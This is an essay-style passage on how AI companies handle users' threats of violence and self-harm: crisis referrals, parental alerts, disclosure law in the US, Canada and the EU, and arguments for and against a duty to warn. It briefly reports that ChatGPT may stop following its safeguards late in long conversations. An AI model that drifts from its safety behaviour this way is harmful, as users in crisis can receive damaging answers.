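Anthropic or its chief executive was the target in two of the four Claude cases. A company that reviews threats against itself is entitled to call the police, but it may refer a vague threat against its own staff more readily than one against strangers. Anthropic hasn't explained its criteria for the Korean referral. Publishing separate counts of threats against the company and against others would let outsiders check for a double standard.

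### Self-harm

When users are a danger only to themselves, companies mostly avoid contacting the police and rely on crisis lines, parents or a person the user has chosen.

A chatbot can refer people to crisis lines without a human reviewer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or a directory of helplines elsewhere. The company estimates that 0.15% of users express such intent each week. That is 1.35 million cases, and reading each for five minutes would take about 2,800 full-time staff, so the referrals have to be automatic. Mistaken referrals also do little harm, since people can ignore a helpline number they don't need.

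The weakness of this method is that it relies on the assistant to do it. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a separate classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai and displays a banner with local helplines. Because the banner doesn't depend on what Claude writes, it should still work when Claude's training becomes less effective in a long conversation.

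In the fall of 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. If the automated system and then trained reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. The parents receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversation.

Human review protects teenagers from having a song lyric or a school essay reported to their parents, but it takes time, and tests by Common Sense Media found that alerts often came late or not at all. A reviewer can also notice that a teenager is afraid of a parent, which an automatic alert might miss. Alerting that parent could make things worse. OpenAI's published exception for contacting the authorities applies when it can't reach a parent and doesn't cover cases where the parent is the problem.

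OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support. This avoids much of the privacy objection because the user agrees in advance and picks the person. It can't help people who never set it up or have nobody to name, and they may be the ones at greatest risk. The announcement mentions human reviewers for parental alerts but not for trusted contacts.

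In its April statement, OpenAI promises to notify police only about harm to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT tells adults to seek emergency help themselves. The two dangers can overlap, as they did in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed other people and herself. A reviewer who sees both has to apply the rule for threats to others.

### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, the main law on voluntary disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing what users write. An exception in section 2702 lets such a company give messages to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

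This exception permits a report but doesn't require one. The belief has to be honest, but it doesn't have to be correct. It is unsettled whether the Act covers conversations with an AI, since the user is writing to the company's own software, not to another person. If it does, a slow-moving case like the one in June 2025 fits the exception badly, because OpenAI had concluded there was no emergency. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, which the emergency exception doesn't mention. An alert to a parent or friend needs another legal basis, such as consent, because the exception covers only disclosures to government.

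Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material, but it has no equivalent duty for a threat to shoot people at a school. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent violation must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material.

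California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law doesn't require anyone to call the police or a parent. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

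Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, allows a company to disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. As in the United States, the law does not require the company to do so. If the company does disclose the information and the person it concerns is alive, the company must inform that person in writing without delay.

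Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, would add duties for AI companies. One, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), is to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Bruno says the protocol would interrupt certain conversations to direct the user to human help. That would have shown the Tumbler Ridge attacker a helpline, which isn't the same as telling the RCMP. In a statement, the Government of British Columbia (2026) had asked Ottawa for something closer to that, "clear reporting thresholds" for all AI companies.

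The bill defines chatbots broadly. The definition depends on whether a system can be used to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, even if the developer didn't intend that, according to *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* by the Canadian law firm Osler. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude could be covered, but a company's internal assistant probably wouldn't be. In late September the bill had not passed second reading in the House of Commons, according to Western Standard's *Marc Miller says online safety bill raises ‘fine line’ over legitimate discussion*.

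In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already imposes a reporting duty on hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a past, present or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. The threat doesn't have to be imminent. It is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as a hosting service, because it stores what users write but also generates the replies. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the Act, which suggests that it considers at least part of its service covered. If Article 18 applies to chats, an account like the one in June 2025 might have required a report in Europe, depending on how strong the reviewers' suspicion was.

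### The argument for a duty to warn

The argument that companies should have to report threats has five premises:

1. The company's reviewers have concluded that a user may well kill or seriously injure someone.
2. Telling the police or the intended victim would make that less likely.
3. The expected benefit is greater than the harm to people whom reviewers report by mistake.
4. Anyone who knows of such a danger and can reduce it at little cost to themselves ought to do so.
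5. Companies left to decide for themselves will report too few cases.

The first four, if true, establish a moral duty. The last is needed for a legal one.

The usual precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient at a university clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. American law doesn't ordinarily require people to control the conduct of others, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

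An AI company has a much weaker relationship with a user than a therapist has with a patient. The therapist has met the patient and is trained to assess him, whereas the company has only text from one of hundreds of millions of accounts. Supporters of a legal duty can reasonably reply that it would begin only after trained staff have read the conversations and found a serious danger, which puts them closer to the therapist's position. But if reading a chat creates the duty, a company can avoid liability by reading fewer chats, so the law would probably also need to set a minimum standard for review.

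*Tarasoff* also shows the risk of relying on the police. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the woman. When a threat names a particular person, telling that person may do more good than telling the police.

#### Low precision

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent threats, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers report eight of those ten and 5% of the rest, the police receive about 508 reports, and about 500 of them concern people who would not have attacked anyone.

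This doesn't refute the argument. If reporting prevents one attack in ten, those 508 reports would prevent 0.8 attacks a year on average. Most people would probably accept 500 phone calls or polite visits for that, but far fewer would accept 500 armed searches. The objection is stronger when the police can't handle the volume. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found that American police were overwhelmed by mandatory reports of child abuse material and had trouble picking out the urgent ones. Companies have an incentive to send too many reports when they can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting poorly.

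A clearinghouse with its own threat assessors could sort reports before they reach local police. This would cost money but place the reporting threshold under public control. Bruno similarly objects both to reporting every disturbing conversation and to a private threshold that nobody can examine.

#### Deterrence

People who know that a chat can lead to a police visit may stop confiding in it, including people with violent thoughts whom a good answer might calm. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed its policy in 2025. The best evidence comes from therapy. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by 5%, possibly because patients became less candid or therapists avoided dangerous ones. This is only one study, the laws' effect is hard to separate from other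 differences between states that affect homicide, and ChatGPT isn't a therapist. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more warnings would reduce deaths.

As the policy becomes better known, careful planners can learn to avoid being flagged, so a growing share of referrals will probably concern people who were venting, like the man in Namyangju. Deterrence is a stronger objection in self-harm cases, because the person who stops talking is the one in danger. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep police out of most self-harm cases.

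#### The danger of police contact

A police visit meant to protect people can injure or kill someone. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. Korean police kept a tactical unit on standby for a man who, they later learned, had been swearing at a chatbot. A company can reduce the danger by sending the whole conversation instead of only the worst sentence, and by saying how uncertain it is. Police can check their records before visiting, and some places can send a mental health team instead of armed officers.

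OpenAI and Anthropic serve users around the world, including in countries where the police can't be trusted with a report about a user. A report that would be reasonable in Canada could expose a user elsewhere to torture, or to prosecution over something unrelated in the same chat. A duty to warn should therefore allow exceptions where the police are a serious danger to the user.

#### Whether companies report too little

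Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody examines AI companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology. Before February 2026, that conflict of interest probably discouraged companies from reporting threats, because a report takes staff time, alarms users and has little commercial benefit.

Since then the incentives have changed. A company that stays silent risks another lawsuit like British Columbia's, while a person it reports by mistake has far less power to sue. Anthropic's referral of the man in Namyangju may be an early sign of this change. If so, companies may now report too much, and a law would need to limit reporting as well as require it. The best case is for a narrow duty to report when trained reviewers find a serious threat against identifiable people, whether or not it is imminent. Companies would have to publish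 how many people they report, and an independent body would check a sample of cases, including some that reviewers decided not to refer.
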